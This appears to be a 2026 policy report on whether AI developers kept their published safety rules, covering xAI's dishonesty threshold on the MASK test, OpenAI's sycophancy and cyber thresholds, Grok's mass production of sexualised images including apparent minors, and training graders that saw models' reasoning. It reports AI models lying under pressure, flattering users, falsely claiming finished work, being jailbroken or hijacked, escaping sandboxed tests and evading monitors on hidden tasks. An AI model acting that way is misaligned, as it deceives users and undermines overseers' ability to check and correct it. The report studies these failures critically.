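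OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, accepts that this was a large improvement in the short term but warns that a model trained this way may learn to flatter people without their noticing. The worry is reasonable because a model can increase its reward by flattering less or by flattering in ways the grader misses. The figures from real traffic are somewhat reassuring, but only if OpenAI's method of detecting sycophancy there could recognise subtler flattery.

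OpenAI has since shown that it can use behavioural tests to block a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking alignment evaluations" that the company introduced before making Astra widely available to its own staff as a coding agent. It introduced them mainly because Astra was so capable at hacking, which is a very different concern from whether a chatbot flatters its users.

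### Sycophancy in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, has no section on sycophancy. Neither does its *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but readers of these cards cannot compare the new models with the 2025 scores.

The closest published substitute is a test of emotional reliance, an area OpenAI made a priority in October 2025. A simulated user holds a long conversation with the model, and OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that follow its policy. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961, against 0.989 for the model it replaced. The test covers only part of the problem, because a model could agree with every false claim a user makes without encouraging any dependence. The July card includes tests in which a patient suggests a diagnosis, but they measure whether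 a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the suggestion influenced it, not how often the model goes along with it.

A newer method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, could help. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and labels the results automatically. It can then estimate, before release, how often the model will misbehave in real conversations. In July OpenAI used the method to look for disallowed content and for misconduct such as false claims of finished work. It could presumably use the method to look for flattery too.

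The August card also contains a conflict much like the one in April 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages violated policy, compared with 3.3% of the previous model's. OpenAI called the increase statistically significant but released the model the same day, explaining that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments.

This is a better reason than OpenAI had in April 2025. OpenAI used the online experiments to look for the harm itself, not just for signs that users were happy, and it had made the simulated conversations deliberately hard, so their failure rates do not represent ordinary use. But a serious failure that is rare in ordinary use is also easy to miss in a limited experiment, which is why companies build hard tests. Alongside the result, OpenAI mentions no change to the release, only that it will keep monitoring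 and investigate why its offline and online results differ. It had promised the same investigation three months earlier in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), after a smaller decline in test performance on emotional reliance.

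## Two models released past a published risk threshold

OpenAI had no numerical limit for flattery when it released the April 2025 update. That August, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit by more than 20 percentage points. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as having reached a published threshold for hacking ability. Critics allege that OpenAI skipped some of the safeguards the threshold required. Both companies published the results themselves, so the disputes are mostly about what the rules covered.

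### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

xAI's limit uses a test called MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, object that many tests of honesty really measure accuracy. A model that makes a false statement may be lying or may just be wrong, and comparing the statement with the truth can't distinguish the two. MASK compares it with what the model believes.

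Testers first put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, and record its answer. In a separate conversation, without that pressure, they ask questions that bring out its belief. Then they check whether the answer contradicts the belief.

Suppose a museum instructs a model to promote its collection, and a visitor asks whether the museum owns the original *Mona Lisa*. The model says it does. When testers ask in a neutral conversation where the painting hangs, the model consistently says the Louvre, so its answer to the visitor was a lie. If it had also told the testers that the painting hangs in the museum it was promoting, it would have been wrong but honest.

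The two scores are simple:

Dishonesty rate = questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it ÷ all questions

Honesty score = 1 − dishonesty rate

The honesty score is generous, because a model also gets credit for dodging the question or for having no settled belief to contradict.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six forms of the pressure. Some prompts ask for invented statistics or disinformation. Others ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or test whether it will stand by a false statement it has just made. In *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems*, a summary for general readers, the MASK team reports that it tested 30 widely used models and found that larger models knew more but were no more honest.

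### xAI's limit and the model that exceeded it

An early draft framework from xAI (2025) applied only to models the company had not yet begun to develop. xAI planned to update the draft within three months but took six. The full version, which xAI (2025) published on 20 August, set two numerical conditions for "system deployment". A model had to maintain "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" and answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

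xAI did not explain why it had chosen one half. A model that lies in 49% of pressured conversations would pass, which is hardly a demanding standard, and xAI's main model at the time, Grok 4, scored 43%.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) came out six days later. Grok Code Fast 1 is an agentic coding model that reads and edits files and runs programs by itself. Its dishonesty rate was 71.9%. xAI thought this might be partly a side effect of its safety training, which taught the model to answer every request unless it clearly expressed an intent to do something on a list of prohibited activities. A request to mislead somebody often wouldn't involve any of those activities.

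xAI wrote that it had evaluated the model before release and that the MASK score came from the final version. Nothing in the card suggests that the company delayed or restricted the model because of the score, so this was an unused measurement.

xAI had made the model available under the codename "sonic" in the week before announcing it, and had updated it several times in response to users' comments. Some developers may therefore have been using Grok Code Fast 1 before anyone had tested the final version.

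### Does the limit apply to a coding model?

Gallagher summarises xAI's defence as a claim that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. That is a fair account of what the defence implies, but xAI never mentioned the threshold in the model card. It wrote that the model was "intended for agentic coding applications", that it did not expect wide use of the model as a general assistant, and that the MASK results therefore did "not currently pose serious concerns".

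This argument has some merit. xAI ran MASK by sending the model ordinary messages, without the coding software it would normally run in. Most MASK questions are about what a model tells people, while a coding agent spends much of its time editing files. xAI also found that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in every dangerous capability it measured. For example, the model solved 22.5% of the hacking challenges in one standard test, compared with 43% for Grok 4.

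But xAI also wrote that it was running most of the same evaluations as for Grok 4 because Grok Code Fast 1 "can be used as a general-purpose chat model". It is odd to test a model because it might be used for general chat and then dismiss a bad result because such use is unlikely.

The limit's wording doesn't help xAI either. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, points out that the limit applied to deployment "full stop", whatever the model's capabilities or intended use. Its author also wonders what theory of losing control of AI would exclude coding agents. Gallagher makes the same objection and argues that agents may pose a greater risk. People usually read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but a coding agent may take many steps before anybody looks at the results.

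MASK doesn't measure whether an agent will lie about its work, such as by claiming that a program passed tests the agent never ran. The objection is therefore a reason to test coding agents more, rather than evidence that this one was dangerous. A more relevant result in the same model card comes from a test of hijacking, in which an attacker tries to divert an agent from its task. The attacks on Grok Code Fast 1 succeeded 26.9% of the time, and xAI had set no limit for that rate.

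xAI had a better defence available. Its framework allowed that "for a particular modality and/or type of release", the expected benefits might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. xAI could have invoked this clause and explained the benefits. It didn't, and its own example of such a release was one to trusted parties, which is some way from general sale. A clause this broad also raises the question of whether the limit could ever have stopped anything.

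The LessWrong author thinks the limit was nearly worthless because MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger the limit was supposed to address. This criticism is probably right, but it is a reason to replace the limit rather than exceed it, and xAI had published the limit less than a week before. xAI had not replied when the author reposted the article about a week after first publishing it.

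### Later Grok models

xAI's next breach, which Gallagher doesn't mention, involved a general-purpose model, so the coding argument could not apply to it. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) covers this cheaper model, which can answer with or without reasoning first. Its dishonesty rate was 47% with reasoning and 63% without.

xAI also tried adding an instruction to answer truthfully and not mislead the user. This cut the rate to 21% with reasoning but only to 54% without, which was still over the limit. It is unclear whether users got even that improvement. In one passage of the card, xAI wrote that it had implemented such an instruction, and in another that the deployed system prompt did not include one. The framework it had published a month earlier stated that xAI "directly instructs its models to not deceive".

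xAI advised developers who particularly needed truthfulness to turn reasoning on and add the instruction themselves. That was useful advice, but it left the decision to customers and did not change the release. xAI might have argued that the system as a whole passed because one of its two modes did. It offered no such argument in the card, where it didn't mention the limit at all.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Limit in force |
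|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | September 2025 | 47% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | September 2025 | 63% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | November 2025 | 49% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | November 2025 | 46% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 27% (modified test) | Below 50% |
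| Grok 4.20, multiple agents | April 2026 | Not reported | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 2026 | 0.67% (new grading) | None |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% (new grading) | None |

Gallagher mistakenly describes the 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking as an honesty rate. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives it as the dishonesty rate. The honesty score was therefore 51%, and the model passed. It would have failed with an honesty score of 49%.

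The model passed very narrowly, and xAI had allowed no safety margin. A result from 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so another set of similar questions could easily have put the model over the limit. Its score was also worse than Grok 4's 43%, although xAI wrote that honesty training had reduced the model's lying, presumably compared with a version without it.

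The limit on biology and chemistry questions had a similar gap. xAI's filter for Grok 4.1 missed 3% of plain requests for restricted biology knowledge and none of those for chemistry, both below 1 in 20. When the requests included a prompt injection, an added instruction meant to trick the system, the filter missed 20% for biology and 12% for chemistry. The model might still have refused the requests that the filter missed. But xAI had not specified whether the limit covered requests with prompt injections, so a reader can't tell whether the system passed.

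xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) shows a large improvement, to 27%, on a modified version of MASK. xAI gave no score for the mode in which several copies of the model work together, because the test's instructions interfered with those given to each copy. This is a reasonable technical explanation, but xAI released the multi-agent mode anyway, without any evidence that it met the limit.

### How the limit disappeared

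The framework xAI (2025) published in late December kept the MASK limit word for word. The next version, in force from 30 June 2026, has no numerical thresholds, so both the MASK limit and the limit on biology and chemistry questions are gone. xAI (2026) now promises to proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and writes that the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

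The revision also tightened some commitments. xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, requires evaluations before any public release, and extends its promise to the development of models as well as their release. It also dropped the clause that allowed benefits to outweigh a bad benchmark result. Much of the new vocabulary comes from the EU's Code of Practice, so the company may have rewritten the framework mainly to satisfy European regulators. Even so, xAI retired the MASK limit, and Zhu searched for published accounts of xAI's revisions and found none.

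xAI continues to run a version of the test. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, the company reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67% and called it "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". For Grok 4.6 the rate was 1.90%, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), which the company corrected five days after publication.

These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because xAI no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. The change is sensible in principle, since a model that plays a dishonest salesman at a user's request is not deceiving that user. If many of Grok Code Fast 1's "lies" were of this kind, its 71.9% is less alarming. But xAI didn't publish scores for its older models under the new grading, so the fall from 27% to 0.67% could come from a more honest model, more lenient grading, or both.

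### GPT-5.3-Codex and the High threshold

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that this was the first launch it was treating as "High capability in the Cybersecurity domain" and that it was "activating the associated safeguards". It described the decision as a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. Altman was less guarded. Fortune (2026) reported that day that he called it "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

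Unlike xAI's limit, the High threshold allows a release once OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk, so compliance depends on OpenAI's safeguards.

OpenAI put several safeguards in place. It trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials. According to *Cyber Safety*, an OpenAI page for developers, automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model that is less capable at hacking. OpenAI also restricted advanced capabilities to trusted users and used threat intelligence to find abuse.

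These safeguards deal mainly with people who misuse the model. The framework also requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. Fortune (2026) describes these as measures to stop an AI from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had apparently not implemented them before release and had therefore broken California law.

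OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misinterpreted the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without human help. Fortune reports that the phrase "in conjunction with" comes from the safety report OpenAI published with the model, where OpenAI had tried to clarify the framework.

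According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of that report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It also wrote that it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, concluded that the framework's wording was unambiguous.

Unlike xAI with Grok Code Fast 1, OpenAI used its measurement, since the High rating led to new monitoring and restricted access. The weak point is that, on OpenAI's interpretation, the safeguards depend on a capability it could not reliably test, so the condition could be met without anyone noticing.

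OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had reached High in cybersecurity, so it assumed that it had. It didn't make the same assumption about autonomy, which it couldn't reliably measure, even though it was advertising the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks". A model that can do long tasks can't necessarily do them unsupervised, but the two abilities are close enough that OpenAI should have explained why it treated the two uncertainties differently.

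### Fair interpretation or evasion?

Written rules need interpretation, and the people who wrote them often know best what they meant. OpenAI's account of its rule's purpose is plausible, because a model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less likely to cause serious harm on its own initiative. It therefore makes some sense to require the extra safeguards only when a model has both abilities. xAI's account is harder to reconcile with its rule, because the limit was part of its plan for preventing loss of control, and coding agents are among the systems that people supervise least.

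The explanations from OpenAI and xAI would be more convincing if the companies had published them before they had results to explain. OpenAI published its clarification with the model it excused, and xAI used the same card to report a high score and explain why it was acceptable. OpenAI also put its clarification in the model's system card rather than in the framework. Seven months later, in September 2026, Zhu's study still counted only one revision of the framework.

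Outsiders can also check whether a company sticks to its interpretation when the facts change, and xAI did not. If the limit exempted only coding models, xAI should have held back the non-reasoning mode of Grok 4 Fast, or at least explained why it didn't. Releasing a general-purpose model at 63% suggests that the limit had little influence on the company's decisions, whatever xAI thought it covered.

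OpenAI's interpretation came into question again in July 2026, after an incident involving rogue OpenAI models. Fortune (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI as saying that an internally deployed model appeared to have met the framework's definition of Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. The founder of The Midas Project agreed and noted that the model had operated independently for days. If they are right, the model would seem to need the extra safeguards even under OpenAI's narrower interpretation from February, because it was at least High in cybersecurity and worked alone for days.

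### SB 53 and the duty to comply

These disputes have legal consequences because a large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a fine under California's SB 53. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Gallagher doubts that the maximum fine of $1 million per violation deters a company like OpenAI, which was worth $730 billion when she wrote.

Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast both came out before SB 53 took effect. But xAI's December framework, in which the company declared that it complied with the law, still contained the 50% MASK limit. A release above that limit could have exposed xAI to a fine until the company removed the number six months later.

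The timing is consistent with xAI removing the limit to avoid liability, but its interest in the EU's code is an equally good explanation. Still, the law gives developers a reason to prefer vague promises. Anyone can compare 71.9% with 50%, but to challenge an "overall judgment", a regulator would first have to establish what evidence the company had and how the company weighed it.

Ambiguity may also help an accused company in court. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but they tend to interpret an unclear penalty in favour of the accused. A developer accused of breaking its own framework is both the drafter and the accused, and it isn't obvious which principle should prevail. If the second does, the developer can use its own careless drafting as a defence.

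The allegation against OpenAI would be a useful test, because the safeguards in question address harms that SB 53 names. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI quotes in its December framework, covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It lists cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading the control of its developer or user, among such incidents. The Midas Project's complaint is still only an allegation. Gallagher, writing after 20 March 2026, mentions no fine or court ruling, and notes that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

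She would prefer outsiders to write the standards. In American accounting, a nonprofit board writes the rules under a federal regulator's oversight, and companies don't draft the standards for their own audits. The policy writer Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lighter approach, arguing that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to write the best standards into law. He may be right about the content of the rules, but an outside body could still decide before the release what a company's existing rule means, without writing standards itself.

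## xAI's ban on sexualised images of real people and what Grok produced

xAI eventually deleted its limit on dishonest models, but it kept an older ban on sexualising children and on making pornographic likenesses of real people. Around New Year 2026, Grok broke that ban in public. Users of the social network X asked Grok to sexualise photographs of women and children, and the chatbot's account posted the results. xAI blocked most of these requests on X within about two weeks, while Grok's separate app and website went on producing sexual images.

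### What the policy banned

xAI's acceptable use policy, in the version that took effect on 2 January 2025, forbids "Depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and "The sexualization or exploitation of children" (xAI, 2025). It also forbids users from violating anyone's privacy or right of publicity, which is the right to control how others use one's likeness.

On 2 January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* described Grok's images of minors as an apparent violation of xAI's policy, so the ban on sexualising children was still in force. The ban on pornographic likenesses almost certainly was too, because the company (now SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI) still had both bans in its policy in August 2026.

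The policy protected adults less than children. An edited picture of a woman in swimwear can humiliate her without being pornographic, so the policy didn't clearly forbid many of the images that caused the outcry, though its privacy clause may have covered them. The August version (SpaceXSI, 2026) closed this gap by banning "Undressing or nudifying real persons" and any other alteration that puts a real person in an intimate or sexual context.

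### How many images Grok made

xAI gave all users image generation and editing in December 2025, according to a lawsuit described by Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Requests surged on 31 December, after Elon Musk, who controls xAI, posted Grok's pictures himself. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for The New York Times, count 311,762 images from the Grok account in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

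The most widely cited estimate of how many were sexualised comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced over eleven days from 29 December. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. It identified 101 (0.5%) as sexualised images of likely children. It then applied these shares to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made in that period and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including some 23,000 of likely children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results.

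Each image in the sample therefore represents about 230 others. Sampling error changes the larger figure by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is based on 101 images, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification errors could be larger. CCDH classified the images without knowing anyone's age. It also counted a picture as sexual if it showed someone in revealing clothing, including swimwear, whether or not the person was real or had consented. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show fictional people, or users who edited their own photographs. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) goes beyond the evidence by writing that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and some images that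 met CCDH's definition might not meet a legal one.

CCDH is also a long-standing opponent of Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on X, but other counts support its conclusion. Conger and colleagues used two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimate that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women, about 200,000 a day. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over a single 24-hour period, which comes to about 160,000 a day.

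The share involving minors is less certain. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, analysed about 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. It found people in minimal clothing in 53% of the images and somebody who appeared to be 18 or younger in 2%. A Google model judged the ages, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The 2% figure is four times CCDH's share, but it includes 18-year-olds and apparently ordinary pictures of children.

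### The restrictions and the routes they missed

People could reach Grok in at least three ways: by mentioning its account on X and getting a public reply, through the separate app, or on the website. xAI introduced two technical restrictions in January, and both applied to X.

| | From 8 January 2026 | From 14 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Only paying users could create images | No editing of real people into revealing clothing |
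| Users affected | Those who did not pay | Everybody on X, including paying users |
| Countries | No limit reported | Reports differ |
| Grok account on X | Far fewer images, though paying users could continue | Mostly ignored requests for the clothing X had named, but still made similar images |
| App | Not covered | Not covered; reportedly still undressed real people |
| Website | Not covered | Not covered; still made sexual images in private |

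The first restriction reduced the number of images but did not forbid any of them. Virginia, one of two states that sued Musk's companies in November 2026, argues that the restriction "simply made that generation profitable".

The second was a real ban, but it is unclear which countries it covered. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that it applied to all users on X. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X said it would stop Grok from undressing real people in places where this is illegal. The two reports may describe separate measures. If they describe the same one, Grok could still have undressed people in countries without such a law.

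About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, the example X had given when it announced the ban, but still put them in other close-fitting clothes. xAI seems to have blocked that example rather than sexualised images more broadly. Reuters also retested Grok, which produced images even when told that the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Months after the January pledge, WIRED found that Grok still hosted sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. This is weaker evidence about the safeguards, because Grok could be hosting images that it would no longer generate.

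The biggest gap in enforcement was outside X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Grok app reportedly still undressed real people after 14 January, and the Times found that both the app and the website still made sexual content in private. xAI had accurately announced that it was restricting "the Grok account", but its policy covers its whole service. From mid-January, xAI enforced the ban fairly well in one part of that service but poorly in the rest.

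A developer can train a model to refuse a request, and the refusal should then work in every product that uses the model. A filter around one product is quicker to add, which makes it attractive in an emergency, but it protects only that product. Every other route to the model needs its own filter, and someone has to test each one. The invented health company in the first section made a similar mistake when it connected its age filter to the test version instead of the public app.

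Restricting Grok on X first was still sensible, because its account there published images where the victim, her colleagues and millions of strangers could see them. A picture generated privately usually does less immediate harm, but the user can post it elsewhere, and xAI's policy makes no exception for private use.

The restriction also made the problem harder to measure. All the counts above used images that Grok had posted publicly, and outsiders can't count what people make in the app. A fall in public images therefore doesn't show how far the total fell. In a letter of 23 January, a group of state attorneys general accepted that xAI's measures appeared to have reduced the volume, but still demanded assurances that the safeguards were "effective, durable, and consistently enforced", according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026).

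To check the adult ban properly, a tester would have to make the same plain request twelve times, covering each of the three routes, from free and paying accounts, in countries with and without a relevant law. The photographs would have to show adults who have agreed to take part. Outsiders can't lawfully test the ban on sexualising children in this way, because making such an image is a crime in places such as California. They have to rely on images that other people have already made public, and the app and website don't provide these.

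### Whether the ban applied to Grok or only to its users

X initially put the responsibility on users. In early January it warned that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). SpaceXSI took a similar position in November. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and told Rankin that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Musk accused the British government of looking for "any excuse for censorship", according to City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*.

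The policy's wording gives xAI some support. xAI addressed it to "anyone using our Service", and the stated penalty is suspension or loss of the account. Read literally, the policy forbids people to ask for such images, but in it xAI never promised that Grok would refuse.

It seems fair to treat xAI's ban as a constraint on Grok as well as on its users, though it is less explicit than OpenAI's instruction to ChatGPT not to enable self-harm. A ban that applied only to users might make sense for a company that sells paintbrushes, but Grok's users only asked for the pictures, while xAI's software made them and xAI's own account published them. A company can't sensibly forbid a picture and also supply it to everyone who asks. In January, X also claimed "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content.

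The phrase "bad actors" also implies that users had to defeat a safeguard. Some apparently did, since Virginia alleges that people openly traded jailbreaks and that Musk's companies were slow to respond. Images made with jailbreaks don't count against xAI under the criteria for an unimplemented prohibition. But Vergnolle writes that simple text requests were enough, and it is hard to believe that making millions of images in nine days took special skill. The policy was in force, and Grok repeatedly violated it in response to ordinary requests. The violation is clearest for images of children, because the policy forbade sexualising them in any way.

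Several news outlets also reported an apparent confession from Grok. Asianet Newsable's *Grok attributes surge in sexual images to lapse in safeguards* quotes a post in which Grok said it was "urgently" fixing the lapses. The chatbot generated that text, so it is not evidence of what xAI's engineers knew or were doing. xAI did not respond to Bloomberg or The New York Times.

### Was it deliberate?

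xAI certainly chose to allow sexual content. It offered a "spicy mode" for explicit images and used it to market Grok, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). Virginia's lawsuit goes further, arguing that for Musk's companies "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". It says that Grok's published system prompt told the model to "assume good intent" and not to treat certain words for young people as proof that somebody was underage. In a doubtful case, such instructions work directly against a ban on sexualising children.

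A company can allow sexual images in general and still ban them for children and real people. Musk drew roughly this line when he said that Grok should allow some nudity of "imaginary adult humans", comparable to an R-rated film. But the line only works if the system can distinguish imaginary adults from real people and children. People in photographs that users upload for editing are usually real. Age is harder to judge, which is a reason to refuse when in doubt. xAI added an editing tool to a product with loose sexual settings and gave it to everybody on X, so breaches of its policy were easy to foresee.

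That could still have been carelessness. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team supposedly had two or three people for most of 2025, and a team that small could easily miss an obvious problem. Carelessness is a poorer explanation for what happened after 14 January. By then xAI knew about the images and had shown that it could block most of the requests on X, but it left the app and website open to them. It may have needed more time, or considered private images less urgent.

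Whether the failure was deliberate doesn't affect its classification, which depends on what the policy forbade and what the system did. It does affect the remedy, because a company that forgot a filter may only need better testing, while one that omitted it to attract users needs a penalty larger than the gain. X's head of product announced on 6 January that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and his post doesn't establish a motive, but it suggests that blocking them sooner might have had a commercial cost.

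### What regulators have done

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. When X announced its second restriction, Ofcom (2026) called it "a welcome development" but continued the investigation. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

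Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in mid-October, with no provisional finding. Ofcom had discovered that some age-restricted pornography on X was accessible to accounts that had not proved their age. X fixed this problem, which was not directly related to Grok. Ofcom then set aside the duties specific to children to concentrate on illegal content, which includes intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. City AM points out that Britain's rules were designed for content posted by users and are unclear about content generated by the platform's own software.

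The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X sent it a risk assessment before deploying Grok features with a critical impact on X's risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If xAI and X never assessed the image tool before release, they had no bad result to ignore, and they failed to measure the harm as well as to implement the ban.

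The Commission had not reached a decision by early December. It has fined X €120 million under the same law, but that fine was for the platform's misleading blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A list of fines in inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* includes no others for X.

Both of these investigations concern Grok on X, so they could end in large fines without settling anything about the app or the website. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead addressed the developer, ordering xAI on 16 January to stop creating sexually explicit images of people without their consent, and any sexual images of minors, by whatever route. He gave the company five days to confirm what steps it was taking. When The Mendocino Voice asked xAI about his investigation for *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes*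 (2026), the company replied without addressing the questions. Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* (2026) lists the case as under investigation.

A newer EU rule also applies to the AI system itself. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell or operate in the EU AI systems that generate intimate images without consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law before enforcing the existing one, a fair complaint after ten months without a decision. But the new ban covers standalone apps, which a law about large platforms may not.

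The lawsuits that Virginia and Oregon filed on 23 November rely instead on consumer protection law. Virginia alleges that Musk's companies misrepresented "that they implemented and enforced safeguards", including in X's January statements about its restrictions. It is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. If a court agrees, a company could be liable for advertising a safeguard that its product lacks. That would give developers a reason to build the safeguards they announce, or to announce fewer.

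## Developers' own rules that failed during training and testing

xAI's ban failed in a public product, where anybody could see the results. Developers also have rules for how they train and test models, and when one of those fails, outsiders usually find out only if the company discloses it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that automated graders had seen models' written reasoning during training, which both companies try to prevent. They and Meta also disclosed that models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection.

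### Graders that saw the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs of planned misbehavior. If the graders that score the model during training can read it too, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it was still not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). The paragraph describes a practice and doesn't promise anything, but such a statement would count as fully binding under Zhu's coding rules for safety frameworks.

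Four months later, Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that it had accidentally broken the rule. A technical error had let the code that assigns rewards see the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes (attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. The error also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic later reported it in 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7.

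It is unclear how long the error went unnoticed. Anthropic had finished Opus 4.6 by early February and disclosed the problem on 7 April, at least two months after the error, though it may have discovered the problem some time before then. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted in August, traces the leak to several misconfigurations in the software behind its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. The company did not explain what had led it to look. It wrote that by that spring it was producing environments faster than it could vet them.

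Anthropic doesn't know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons. In one test, a model has to complete a hidden task without being detected. Among attempts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. The increase may be unrelated to the error, since Mythos Preview was much more capable in general. In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase. Performance did not suffer, so the model was probably not hiding useful information in the wording.

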